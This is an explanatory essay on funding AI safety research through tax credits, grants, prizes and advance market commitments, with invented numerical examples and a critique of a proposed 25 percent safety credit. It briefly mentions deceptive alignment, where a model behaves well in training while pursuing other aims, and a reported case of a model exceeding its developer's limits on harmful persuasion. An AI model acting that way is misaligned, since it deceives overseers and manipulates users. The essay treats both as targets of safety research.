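# Tax Credits, Grants, Prizes and Advance Market Commitments as Ways to Fund AI Safety Research

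## What are the four instruments, and why use them for AI safety?

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and be testable. Researchers typically look for signs that a model is deceiving its users, make it harder to get instructions for a weapon from a model, or measure what a model could do without its restrictions. Capability research is meant to make systems able to do more, and a single project can serve both purposes. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), philanthropic foundations and governments all fund some safety research.

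A government that wants more AI safety research than other funders will pay for can add money in four ways. It can offer a tax credit, which lowers the cost of qualifying research that a firm chooses to do. It can award a grant to a project it has picked. It can offer a prize for a result. Or it can make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that nobody has built yet. Governments had used all four in other fields, from vaccines to autonomous vehicles, before AI safety became a policy question.

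### Why companies buy too little safety research

An external benefit is the part of a project's value that goes to people other than those who pay for it. In an invented example, a developer could spend $10 million on a method for finding hidden goals in a model. The method would save the developer $6 million and be worth another $30 million to rivals who copied it and members of the public who escaped harm. The project is worth $36 million in total, but a developer that considers only its own finances will turn it down because it would lose $4 million. A payment of slightly more than that would change the decision.

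Safety research plausibly fits this pattern. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, starts by observing that ideas and algorithms must be paid for up front and leak to competitors more easily than machinery does. The leak matters most for exploratory research. Developers have worked extensively on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, because it improves the products they sell now. A new kind of system with mathematically provable safety guarantees would need years of exploration, and others could use the findings. The study infers all this from the economics of research in general and from the youth of the field. It presents undersupply as a strong suspicion and does not measure it.

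Safety research also benefits people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery, which harms the person depicted, who has no contract with the company whose model produced it. A company has even less reason to pay for research that would prevent harm when that harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

Even when businesses have contracts with each other, a business that invests in safety may not capture all of the value it creates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty from accidents,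 *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. Every agency benefits from data the provider adds, but an agency that adds its own data helps only itself.

The provider invests first and bargains over access fees afterwards, so it receives only the share of the gain that it can negotiate. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest less than would maximise either the industry's profit or total market welfare. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot takes business from its rivals. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes, so the provider's underinvestment appears even for the kind of safety that customers notice.

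Time pressure also weakens the incentive to invest in safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies developers who race to build a new system and divide their computing power between performance and safety. It borrows the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. A developer that does not bear the full cost of an accident has a reason to skimp on that tax to finish first. The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* that the draft prospectus of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases necessary to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

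*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may also keep developers from studying or publicising problems that would hurt sales or invite regulation. Making research cheaper does little about this, because the company fears the findings. Funding outside researchers does more, provided they can get access to the systems.

### What companies will pay for anyway

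Companies still have commercial reasons to work on some kinds of safety. A chatbot loses business if it invents company policies, insults customers, or makes the news for helping someone commit a crime. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses hallucination, the tendency of language models to present fabrications as fact, as its main example. Unreliable answers slow adoption in finance and other high-stakes work, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. On this account, much safety work is also work on product quality, and competition should produce a good deal of it.

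Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point when he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). *Catalytic Regulation*, published by AI Frontiers, cites the precedent of Volvo, which successfully bet that buyers cared about safety when its competitors were focused on horsepower.

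The commercial motive for safety research weakens as accidents become rarer and larger. Customers comparing products can't see that research has made an already unlikely catastrophe less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a startup quickly spending its investors' money has more reason to fear falling behind next year than a disaster that may never come. It cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased decision-making among its examples of safety research, which is consistent with the idea that research on catastrophe is the neglected part. But the survey records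 what researchers want, and the press reports cover a few incidents at a few firms.

Companies could in principle close some of this gap together. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one careless owner could ruin them all, so they set up a joint body that inspects plants and conducts research. It works unusually well, but the operators created it only because of the accident, and it has needed the threat of federal regulation to keep going.

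So the case for a subsidy covers safety research that companies don't find profitable. Public money for work they would do anyway mostly replaces private money.

### How much money is involved

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety research. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, and covers only that company in one sample week in July. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research that week went to safety, as The Indian Express reported in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent.

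The six percent can be converted into dollars only roughly. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million. This figure is rough because the sample week fell just outside those six months, the spending includes internal use that is not research, and the total leaves out salaries.

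The percentage depends on how Anthropic classified its work. It counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which lowers the safety share. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also notes that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people. The prospectus does not disclose what the company spends on safety research.

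*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, gives a looser estimate, that developers invest "tens to hundreds of times" as much in power as in safety. Anthropic, which has long advertised its concern with safety, is near the bottom of that range at sixteen to one. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from July 2026, reports that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, about two-thirds of it in the first half of 2026. The digest warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that the same grant can appear under two funders. Some of the money also goes to training programmes and career support, so adding these sums to company research budgets would not give a meaningful total.

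A low share does not prove that safety research is underprovided, since 6 percent might be enough if safety problems were easy. But people who have named a target have mostly gone higher. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023, and that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The economist Chad Jones has tried to derive a figure from people's own interest in staying alive. According to *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, he finds that even a purely selfish person should give up between 1 and 15 percent of their income for safety research. The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on how great one thinks the danger is.

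### The four instruments

Instead of paying for safety research, governments can require it, make developers liable for accidents, or oblige them to carry insurance. One reason for caution about requirements is that strict ones might drive the provider out of the market. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict standards cut profits. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give a political reason, which is that American policymakers see themselves in a race with China and resist any rule that slows only American firms. A tax incentive can make safety research profitable while leaving capability research as profitable as before. Some readers will see this as the weakness of the whole approach, since developers keep their incentive to race, but governments can fund safety research and regulate developers at the same time.

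A **tax credit** lets a firm subtract a fixed share of its qualifying spending from the tax it owes. At a rate of 20 percent, the $10 million project described earlier would earn $2 million, too little to change the developer's mind. A rate above 40 percent would be enough, but the firm would also receive it for every qualifying project it meant to fund anyway. A firm that owes no tax gets nothing from an ordinary credit that year. A refundable credit pays out in cash any amount that exceeds the tax owed, which matters in an industry where a company such as Anthropic could report an operating loss of about $8 billion for 2025.

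An appropriated **grant** is money that a legislature approves and an agency awards to a chosen project before anyone knows the results. The agency can pay the whole $10 million, including to a university that owes no tax. It can also seek out projects that companies have declined. If it chooses badly, the public pays for a failed experiment.

An **inducement prize** is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The goal might be a tool that finds deliberately planted misbehaviour in a test model with a given reliability. Five teams may each spend $2 million and only one collects, so to attract teams the reward has to cover the risk of losing as well as the cost of the work.

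An **advance market commitment** is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that meets a set specification once it exists. A prize can go to a single working prototype, whereas under a commitment the developer earns money by delivering units, so it also has to solve manufacturing. Commitments are therefore better suited to products a customer can install, such as a device that shows an inspector what the chips in a data centre are doing, than to theorems.

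| Instrument | Who chooses the project | When the money moves | Who bears the loss if the research fails | What someone must check before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The firm, within the legal definition of qualifying research | After the firm has spent its own money and filed a tax return | The firm and the public, in proportion to the credit rate | That the firm spent the money and the work qualifies |
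| Grant | The agency, usually from researchers' proposals | Before or during the work | Mostly the public | That the plan and the team merit the money |
| Inducement prize | Entrants, once the sponsor has set the goal | After an entrant meets the goal | The entrants | That the result meets the goal |
| Advance market commitment | Developers, once the sponsor has set the specification | After delivery of a working product | Developers and their investors | That the product meets the specification and, in some designs, that customers want it |

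Tax credits and grants are push funding, which pays for research effort, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding, which pays for results. Tax credits count as push funding even though the money arrives after the firm has spent on research, because the firm receives it whether or not the research succeeds.

Pull funding is attractive to a government that cannot tell which team will succeed, because it pays only for success and lets the teams, who know their own chances better than an official does, decide whether to try. But teams must finance the work until they succeed, which favours those with rich backers. Someone must also specify what counts as success. This is feasible for a piece of hardware, but researchers do not agree on what would count as a solution to the general problem of making an advanced system share its designers' intentions.

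### Three tests

Whether any of these instruments is worth its cost depends first on targeting, which is how much of the money goes to valuable work that would not otherwise have happened. A subsidy for work on hallucinations is poorly targeted if developers were already doing that work. Targeting can also fail, less obviously, when the money goes to a company in general rather than to a specific piece of research. In the racing model of Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy buys computing power, which the developer is free to spend on performance. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety in this model, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

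An instrument's information demands are what a government must know, or be able to check, for it to work. Some facts about AI research are fairly easy to observe. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It is harder to tell whether a training run serves safety or capability, and honest safety research can also advance capability. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic had to adopt a rule for such cases to produce its 6 percent figure. A tax authority would also need a rule, and would have to apply it to firms that gain from a generous reading.

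Capture occurs when a programme's rules or awards shift to serve the interests of those it pays. Somebody must write the terms of each instrument, such as a tax credit's definition of qualifying research, a grant programme's call for proposals, a prize's goal or an advance market commitment's product specification. Many of the people who know enough to write these terms work for frontier developers, which would be among the recipients. A developer that persuaded the drafters to count all work on reliability as safety research could collect public money for improving its own product.

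## What must a government know to use each instrument?

Choosing an instrument would be easy for a government that knew what every possible research project would cost and what its results would be worth to society. It could pick the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for each one on delivery, out of general taxes. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002), a survey of how economists compare ways of rewarding research, starts from this case. In practice, researchers usually have a better idea than officials of what a project will cost and whether it will work, and sometimes nobody knows what the result would be worth.

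Gallini and Scotchmer credit the economist Brian Wright with the first formal analysis, in 1983, of how such gaps in knowledge should guide the choice of instrument. Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts. The best of the three depends on what the researchers know that the government does not.

### What researchers know and governments do not

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed period. The inventor can charge a monopoly price, so some people who would have paid what the product costs to make go without it. Economists call this lost value deadweight loss. A monopoly price works like a tax on a single market, and economists generally expect such a tax to do more damage than a broad one. A government with full information would therefore do better to pay the inventor from general tax revenue.

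A patent is useful when only firms know a project's costs and benefits, because no official has to judge the project. Firms can do the screening, and an investor who chooses badly loses money. A prize does better when the sponsor already knows what the result is worth, as an army does when it orders equipment for its own use. The prize can motivate inventors as strongly as a patent, without the monopoly price. A contract suits a sponsor that knows what it wants but not which firm can supply it most cheaply, because the sponsor can negotiate or hold an auction to find out.

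An auction finds the cheapest firm, but a fixed price may give that firm too little reason to work fast. Gallini and Scotchmer report that when a sponsor needs both low cost and speed, the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study a sponsor that cannot verify effort and does not know what it will cost to put a new idea into practice. Their best design relies mainly on favouring the inventor for the follow-on contract if the idea proves valuable enough, with a cash prize as a supplement.

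Economists have also looked for ways to make firms reveal what they know. Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 that the patent authority auction each new patent but only rarely sell it to the highest bidder. The rest of the time, it would release the invention to the public and pay the inventor a prize based on the bids. The small chance of a real sale gives firms a reason to bid honestly. However, their bids reflect only what the invention would earn them. If most of the benefit of safety research goes to people who never buy anything, the government would learn little about that benefit from the bids and would still have to guess its size.

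Sometimes the relevant information is split between firms. One firm could do a project cheaply but thinks the result would be worth little. Another has good evidence that the result would be valuable, but its own costs are too high. Both decline, although the first firm would go ahead if it had the second firm's evidence. Patents, prizes and simple contracts all fail to combine the two firms' information. Frontier developers may well be in this position, since they guard much of their research from each other.

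### Who sets the reward, when it arrives and who pays

Tax credits were largely missing from this debate until *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2013) considered them alongside patents, prizes and grants. *Innovation Law Beyond IP* (Ouellette, 2014) explains the earlier paper's starting point with a calculation. Suppose a project's cost exceeds its expected return by $1, and it has a one-in-ten chance of success. The government can close the gap with a $1 grant, a $1 tax credit or a $10 prize paid only on success. All three have the same average cost to the public and give the same incentive to a researcher who cares only about money and does not mind risk.

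Since the instruments are equivalent in this idealised case, the reasons for preferring one must come from how they differ in practice. Hemel and Ouellette ask about three things:

- **Who decides the size of the reward?** With a grant or a fixed prize, officials set an amount for each project or goal. With a patent or a tax credit, they set only general rules.
- **When does the money move?** Grants and credits are push funding. Prizes and patents are pull funding, which strengthens the incentive to succeed but makes the reward late and uncertain.
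- **Who bears the cost?** Taxpayers fund grants, credits and most prizes, while the buyers of a patented product pay for a patent through its price.

Hemel and Ouellette argue that a tax credit, like a patent, draws on what firms know about their own projects and, like a grant, helps firms that have trouble raising money. They therefore favour credits where innovators have private information about their prospects and limited access to outside capital, and grants where the government is better placed to evaluate projects.

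Both parts of the argument for credits need care when applied to safety research. Companies know most about what a project would earn them, which can be a poor guide to its value for everyone else. Ouellette's argument is also about technology-neutral incentives, which don't require officials to judge what kind of research a firm is doing. A credit for safety research alone isn't neutral, so officials would have to make that judgment.

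For some safety work, it is fairly clear who should pay. Hemel and Ouellette think it is reasonable for buyers of luxury goods to pay for developing them, but hard to defend asking the same of people who need life-saving drugs. Customers who want a more reliable chatbot can likewise pay for one. Nobody can charge everyone who is spared a catastrophe, so general taxation is the natural way to fund research that prevents one.

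### Three projects

A hypothetical company is considering three safety projects, each costing $100 million. The reliability project would make its chatbot fabricate fewer answers. The filter project would stop the chatbot from giving instructions for weapons. The deception project would produce a test that every developer could adopt to look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

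| Project | Cost | Return to the company | Return to society, including the company | Net gain to society | Smallest credit that would bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100 | 120 | 130 | 30 | None needed |
| Filter | 100 | 80 | 150 | 50 | 20% |
| Deception | 100 | 10 | 300 | 200 | 90% |

Without help, the company carries out only the reliability project. A 25 percent credit lowers the company's cost to 75 per project. The government pays 25 towards the reliability project, which the company would have done anyway, and 25 towards the filter, which now costs the company 75 and earns it 80. So 50 of public money produces a net gain to society of 50. The deception project would still lose the company 65, so the company doesn't do it.

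A credit of 90 percent would be enough to get the third project done. The government would then pay 270 for all three, including 90 for reliability work the company would have done anyway and 90 for a filter that needed only 20. The credit would also encourage bad projects, because the company would gain from any project that returned more than a tenth of its cost. It would spend 100 on work worth 15 to itself and nothing to anyone else. It would also have little reason to control its spending, since each extra dollar would cost it only ten cents.

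A tax credit first reaches the projects most valuable to the company, which in this example have the least net value to society. To set the rate well, the government would need to know roughly how many projects are just short of profitable. A credit is a good instrument if many valuable projects resemble the filter, but not if most resemble the deception test.

With a grant, an agency that recognises the value of the deception project can pay the company 90 to do it, or pay a university the full 100, and society gains 200. It doesn't have to fund the reliability project or the filter. But the agency has to know that the deception project is worth 300. Companies have no reason to find out that kind of fact, and every applicant has an incentive to exaggerate it.

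The figure of 300 also depends on other developers being able to use the test. *Innovation Policy Pluralism* (2019), a later article by Hemel and Ouellette, separates the incentive to produce knowledge from the rules for who gets to use it. A government can pay for research and then either put the results in the public domain or let the researcher charge for access. A company that took a 90 percent credit and kept the test secret would deliver much less than 300.

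### When each instrument wins

How accurately the agency must choose projects depends on what happens when it chooses wrongly. Suppose it gives a university 100 for what looks like the deception project, and a wrong choice produces nothing of value. If the agency is right with probability *p*, the average net gain is 300*p* − 100. The grant is worth making if the agency is right more than one time in three, and it yields a larger gain than the 25 percent credit if the agency is right more than half the time. But the credit used only half as much public money, so the agency must be right two times in three to match its gain per dollar. Some studies have found peer reviewers biased against novel ideas, so they may find that accuracy hardest to reach when judging such ideas.

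Now suppose the deception project has an even chance of success, and both its returns arrive only if it succeeds. On average it is worth 150 to society and costs 100, so it is still worth doing. To cover that cost on average, the company must receive 200 when it succeeds. Its private return provides 10, so the prize must be at least 190. The government pays the prize half the time, so the average payment is 95. An up-front grant of 95 would also be just enough, as Ouellette's calculation implies.

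To arrive at 190, however, the government had to know the cost, the odds and the private return. It can set a prize with less information. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that if only one firm is qualified, a prize equal to the social value of the result gives that firm the same interests as society. Here that means a prize of 290, which together with the private return makes 300. The company will then try if its chance of success is better than one in three, which is also when the attempt is worthwhile for society. The government need not know the cost or the odds, only what success is worth, but the average payment rises from 95 to 145.

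A prize is most useful when the agency is a poor judge of ideas and the teams are good judges of their own. If a project has a one in two chance of working, an agency that judges correctly 60 percent of the time loses an average of 10 on each grant of 100 (0.6 × 150 − 100). Under a prize, teams with worthless ideas drop out, provided they know their ideas are worthless. Overconfident teams still waste money, but it is their own rather than the public's.

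Risk shifts the comparison in favour of grants. Suppose the team minds losing a dollar twice as much as it enjoys gaining one. It would lose 100 if the project failed, so it needs a profit of 200 on success, and the prize has to rise from 190 to 290. A small group whose survival depends on the outcome might not enter for any plausible prize.

A prize may not work for a team that lacks cash, even if the team is willing to take the risk. Suppose the team spends 100, the prize comes five years later, and the team's backers require an average return of 15 percent a year. They need to expect 201 back, so the prize would have to be about 392, which is more than success is worth to society. Yet the project is worthwhile for a government that can borrow at 4 percent, since an average benefit of 150 in five years is worth about 123 today, and a grant would let it go ahead.

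*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments can reduce this problem by paying for milestones or by lending. Its main example is NASA's search in the mid-2000s for a way to resupply the International Space Station. After legal challenges, NASA withdrew a contract it had given to a single company and held an open competition with fixed payments for each stage of development. That brought in less wealthy entrants, including SpaceX.

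An open prize may also attract too many teams. If two teams pursue the deception project and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds three times in four. The average value of the result rises from 150 to 225, but the total cost doubles to 200, so society's net gain falls from 50 to 25. A prize of 290 would still attract both teams. Each would have a three-in-eight chance of winning, assuming a coin toss if both succeed, so its expected winnings would be about 109, more than its cost of 100. An agency awarding grants could avoid this by funding only one team.

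Paying a second independent team to work on the same problem would be worthwhile here if success were worth more than 400. But teams are often less independent than they look. Clancy and colleagues warn that approaches resting on the same scientific assumption tend to fail together, so a funder that backs several approaches may be less diversified than it thinks. They also note that competition discourages teams from sharing what they learn. Both problems favour a funder that can choose different approaches and get the people working on them to talk.

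A prize stops working if nobody can tell whether a project has succeeded. If the goal is vague, the sponsor can keep its money by claiming that the winner fell short, and teams that foresee this will invest less. If the goal is precise but based on the wrong measure, the sponsor may have to pay for a useless result. Grants still work when success is hard to judge, because the agency pays for the attempt, but they give researchers less reason to deliver. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health make future grants depend on past success, but this incentive is weak in a field where experts cannot agree on which projects succeeded.

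Like a prize, an advance market commitment needs a clear specification. In the example, a promise to pay an extra 10 on each of the first 19 copies sold would be worth the same 190. Customers' orders would provide some evidence that the test was useful, but the government would have to estimate demand and judge how close the product was to working. Clancy and colleagues illustrate the danger of misjudging this with a 2007 American law that required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of biofuel. Corn ethanol producers already had a mature process and met the targets through 2022. Making ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still required scientific advances, and production fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut the required volumes.

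### Sorting the instruments by what a government can specify

No official can fill in the numbers of the three-project example for a real programme, so Clancy and colleagues replace them with three yes-or-no questions. Can the government state the problem that researchers should work on? Can it specify what would count as a solution, in terms that someone can verify? Can it identify capable teams in advance, if necessary by asking for proposals or consulting experts? The more of these things a government can do, the more instruments it can use. The last column lists the instruments that Clancy and colleagues presume to be the most efficient, before considering matters such as lack of cash.

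| States the problem? | Specifies a solution? | Identifies capable teams? | Presumed most efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | R&D tax credits; training people and building up the field |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Open-ended grants to chosen researchers; government laboratories |
| Yes | No | No | A prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Research contracts; joint ventures; programmes with an active manager |
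| Yes | Yes | No | A prize for meeting a target; milestone payments; advance market commitments; subsidies per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts; grants for specified projects; loans |

AI safety is the paper's example of a problem that a policymaker can state without being able to specify a solution. That would put the field in the middle two rows, ruling out advance market commitments and prizes for a fixed target but leaving room for research contracts, actively managed programmes and a prize for whichever entry performs best. This seems right for the general problem but too pessimistic for some parts of it, such as chip-monitoring hardware, so the questions are better asked about each piece of work separately.

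The table is a reasoned guess at what should work, and Clancy and colleagues leave future research to test whether programmes that follow it get better results. The bottom row looks too strict about grants for specified projects, because they say elsewhere that a well-stated problem is enough to make such grants possible.

A government can use tax credits in every row of the framework because a general R&D credit does not require it to name a problem, describe a solution or find a team. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit restricted to AI safety, drawing on Hemel and Ouellette's ideas about combining instruments. Such a credit requires the government to know more, starting with how to define safety research in a way that tax officials can apply.

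## What would a tax credit for AI safety research pay for?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Congress a two-page design for a safety credit in March 2025. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. Axios judged that a financial incentive would be easier to sell than new rules, since Republicans had almost no interest in regulating AI.

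### The 25 percent credit

Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would receive a credit worth 25 percent of its qualifying investments, alongside the tax incentives that already exist for research in general. Work in eight areas would qualify:

- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
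- alignment with human values
- transparency, including methods for interpreting and explaining what a model does
- governance, including oversight and risk management
- data privacy
- bias and fairness
- human-AI collaboration

To claim the credit, a developer must spend more on these areas than it did the year before and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It must also maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company assesses and controls the risks of its models. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation of the idea, Haykel says this policy should state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies, so they would have had to do little to meet the condition. The proposal contains no penalty for a developer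 that publishes a policy and then breaks it.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit. They could consult the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology about what should qualify. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and force Congress to review the results before renewing it.

### How much would a developer receive?

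Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investments. Applying a 25 percent rate to those investments gives $10 million. But he describes this sum as the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income, which is not the same as a credit.

At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the developer owes $210 million before any relief. A $10 million credit cuts the bill to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of income leaves $990 million to tax and cuts the bill to $207.9 million, a saving of only $2.1 million. The exemption is therefore worth about 5 cents per dollar of research, compared with 25 cents for the credit. The memo to Congress mentions only a credit, so the group probably means the larger figure, but a bill would have to specify which one applies. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a rough sketch on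 the forum LessWrong, proposes letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of what they pay safety researchers. At the same tax rate, that is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, more than the exemption but less than the credit.

The rule that spending must exceed the previous year's leaves a bigger gap, because the credit could apply to all of a developer's qualifying research or only to the increase. Haykel applies the rate to the full $40 million, although he says the rule is meant to reward new investment instead of subsidising what developers already do. Suppose spending rises from $39 million to $40 million and, generously, that the tax break caused the whole increase.

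| What the law provides | Saving to the developer | Public cost per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $10 |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $2.1 million | $2.10 |
| 25% credit on the $1 million increase | $0.25 million | $0.25 |

A credit on all spending would be easy to exploit. A developer that started at $39 million and added $100,000 each year would collect about $99 million over the ten years, in return for $5.5 million of additional research. Developers could also gain by moving research between years. A developer that spent $40 million last year and plans to spend the same in each of the next two gets nothing. If it instead spends $20 million and then $60 million, it gets $15 million for the same total amount of research, with half a year's worth delayed.

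A credit on the increase in spending costs far less but gives a weak incentive, because every extra dollar spent this year raises next year's baseline by a dollar. A developer whose spending keeps growing gains 25 cents now and loses 25 cents a year later. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the net reward is about 2 cents. Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline at, say, average spending in the three years before the law passed. But AI budgets grow so quickly that most safety spending would soon be above any fixed baseline, and the credit would again pay for research developers had already planned.

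Haykel suggests that developers with no taxable income could receive the credit as a refund or sell it to a company that owes tax. Anthropic's computing for safety research cost very roughly $360 million in the first half of 2026, so a 25 percent credit on all of it would have paid that company alone about $90 million.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's case for the tax code

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. Under their framework, the government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

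A research credit could increase safety work even at leading developers, which are rich enough to fund it themselves. Arbel argued this in an April 2026 article for AI Frontiers, using the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Those companies also had plenty of money, but he says the credit changed how they spent additional funds, and hundreds of treatments followed. He thinks AI developers similarly put too little of their resources into safety. By his account, OpenAI gave its safety team only 1 or 2 percent of its computing power after promising a fifth. A credit would only have to change some decisions about where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Because safety budgets are so small, a few such decisions could enlarge them considerably.

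Arbel also sees the credit as preparation for regulation. Nobody yet knows how to write good safety requirements for advanced AI, and research would help show how. Once some developers had adopted better practices, courts could treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. This seems to be the best argument for the credit, because it holds even for people who prefer regulation.

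The orphan drug credit is a weaker precedent than it looks. The 1983 act also gave the makers of these drugs seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit cannot explain all of the treatments. The credit was more generous for most of its life, covering 50 percent of the cost of clinical tests until Congress halved the rate for tax years after 2017. A House bill, *Cameron's Law* (2025), would restore the old rate. Drug companies also work towards a regulator's decision to approve or reject the drug, and safety research has no such end point. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of their article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this and propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as interpretability research and testing against attacks, and refining them later. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability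 research.

The customer incentive pays for results. In Arbel's example, a business gets a 10 percent tax credit on what it spends on a certified model. Certification would cover properties that buyers tend to undervalue, including resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. The incentive would also reach foreign developers who want American customers, much as American energy-efficiency credits led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products. But if customers spent $50 billion a year on certified services, the credit would cost $5 billion, much of it for purchases they would have made anyway. Certifying that a model is free of deceptive alignment would also require a reliable test, which has yet to be invented. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

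Recapture is the only part of the framework that could make a developer lose money. The 2025 draft included other penalties. Its abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), includes escalating tax penalties for non-compliance, and Narotzki describes surcharges on companies that deploy systems which foreseeably harm critical infrastructure or the public. The abstract of the 2026 article mentions recapture but no surcharges. With recapture alone, a developer can lose no more than it has received in credits, which would be $50 million after five years at $10 million a year. A developer that never claimed the credit would risk nothing. Recapture also gives companies a reason to hide their failures, so it would work best alongside a legal duty to report incidents. It is an unreliable source of money for public research because the money arrives only after something has gone wrong.

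### Which research would developers choose?

A tax credit leaves the choice of research to the people who know the systems best. Haykel points out that leading developers have the money, the expertise and the closest access to the technology. An engineer at one of these companies can notice that a new training method has made an unreleased model behave strangely and start investigating the next day without writing a proposal, while an academic with a grant may never learn about it. Some valuable safety research is probably possible only inside developers, and a credit is a simple way to pay for it.

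But developers will choose the research that is worth most to them. In the three-project example, all three projects would fit within the eight areas, yet a 25 percent credit was not enough to get the deception test funded. Some of the areas are also close to ordinary product development. Research on human-AI collaboration could mean designing a better chat interface. Haykel defines fairness research as methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits, which could include improving a chatbot's Portuguese. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list measurement problems and leakage among the pitfalls of taxing AI, and they argue that tax policy on AI has to match specific harms, which the eight areas are too broad to do.

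A narrower list would help, but much research would still be hard to classify. Arbel, in AI Frontiers, cites studies showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models' general capabilities improve, so a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. He calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the most serious objection to a research subsidy. He replies that developers already have ample incentive to work on capabilities, and that it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits.

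This reply shows that the credit would probably not cause much extra capability research, but it gives less assurance that public money would be protected. A developer can carry on with its planned research and have its tax advisers describe more of it as safety work. If a company with $40 million of real safety research also claimed $160 million of reliability work it was already doing, its credit at 25 percent would rise from $10 million to $50 million.

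A credit may also do little for genuine safety work when the obstacle is something other than money. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives two examples of neglect at OpenAI. In one, the company reportedly rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to keep its market lead, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limits for harmful persuasion. The testers needed more time, and a tax credit would not have eased the pressure from competitors. In the other, the leader of a disbanded safety team complained that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. A credit is based on what the computing cost, but the company gives up what it could have earned by using the chips for something else. Suppose chips that cost $1 million to run would bring in $3 million if the company used them to improve its product. If it used them for safety research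 instead, it would give up that $3 million and get $250,000 back from the credit.

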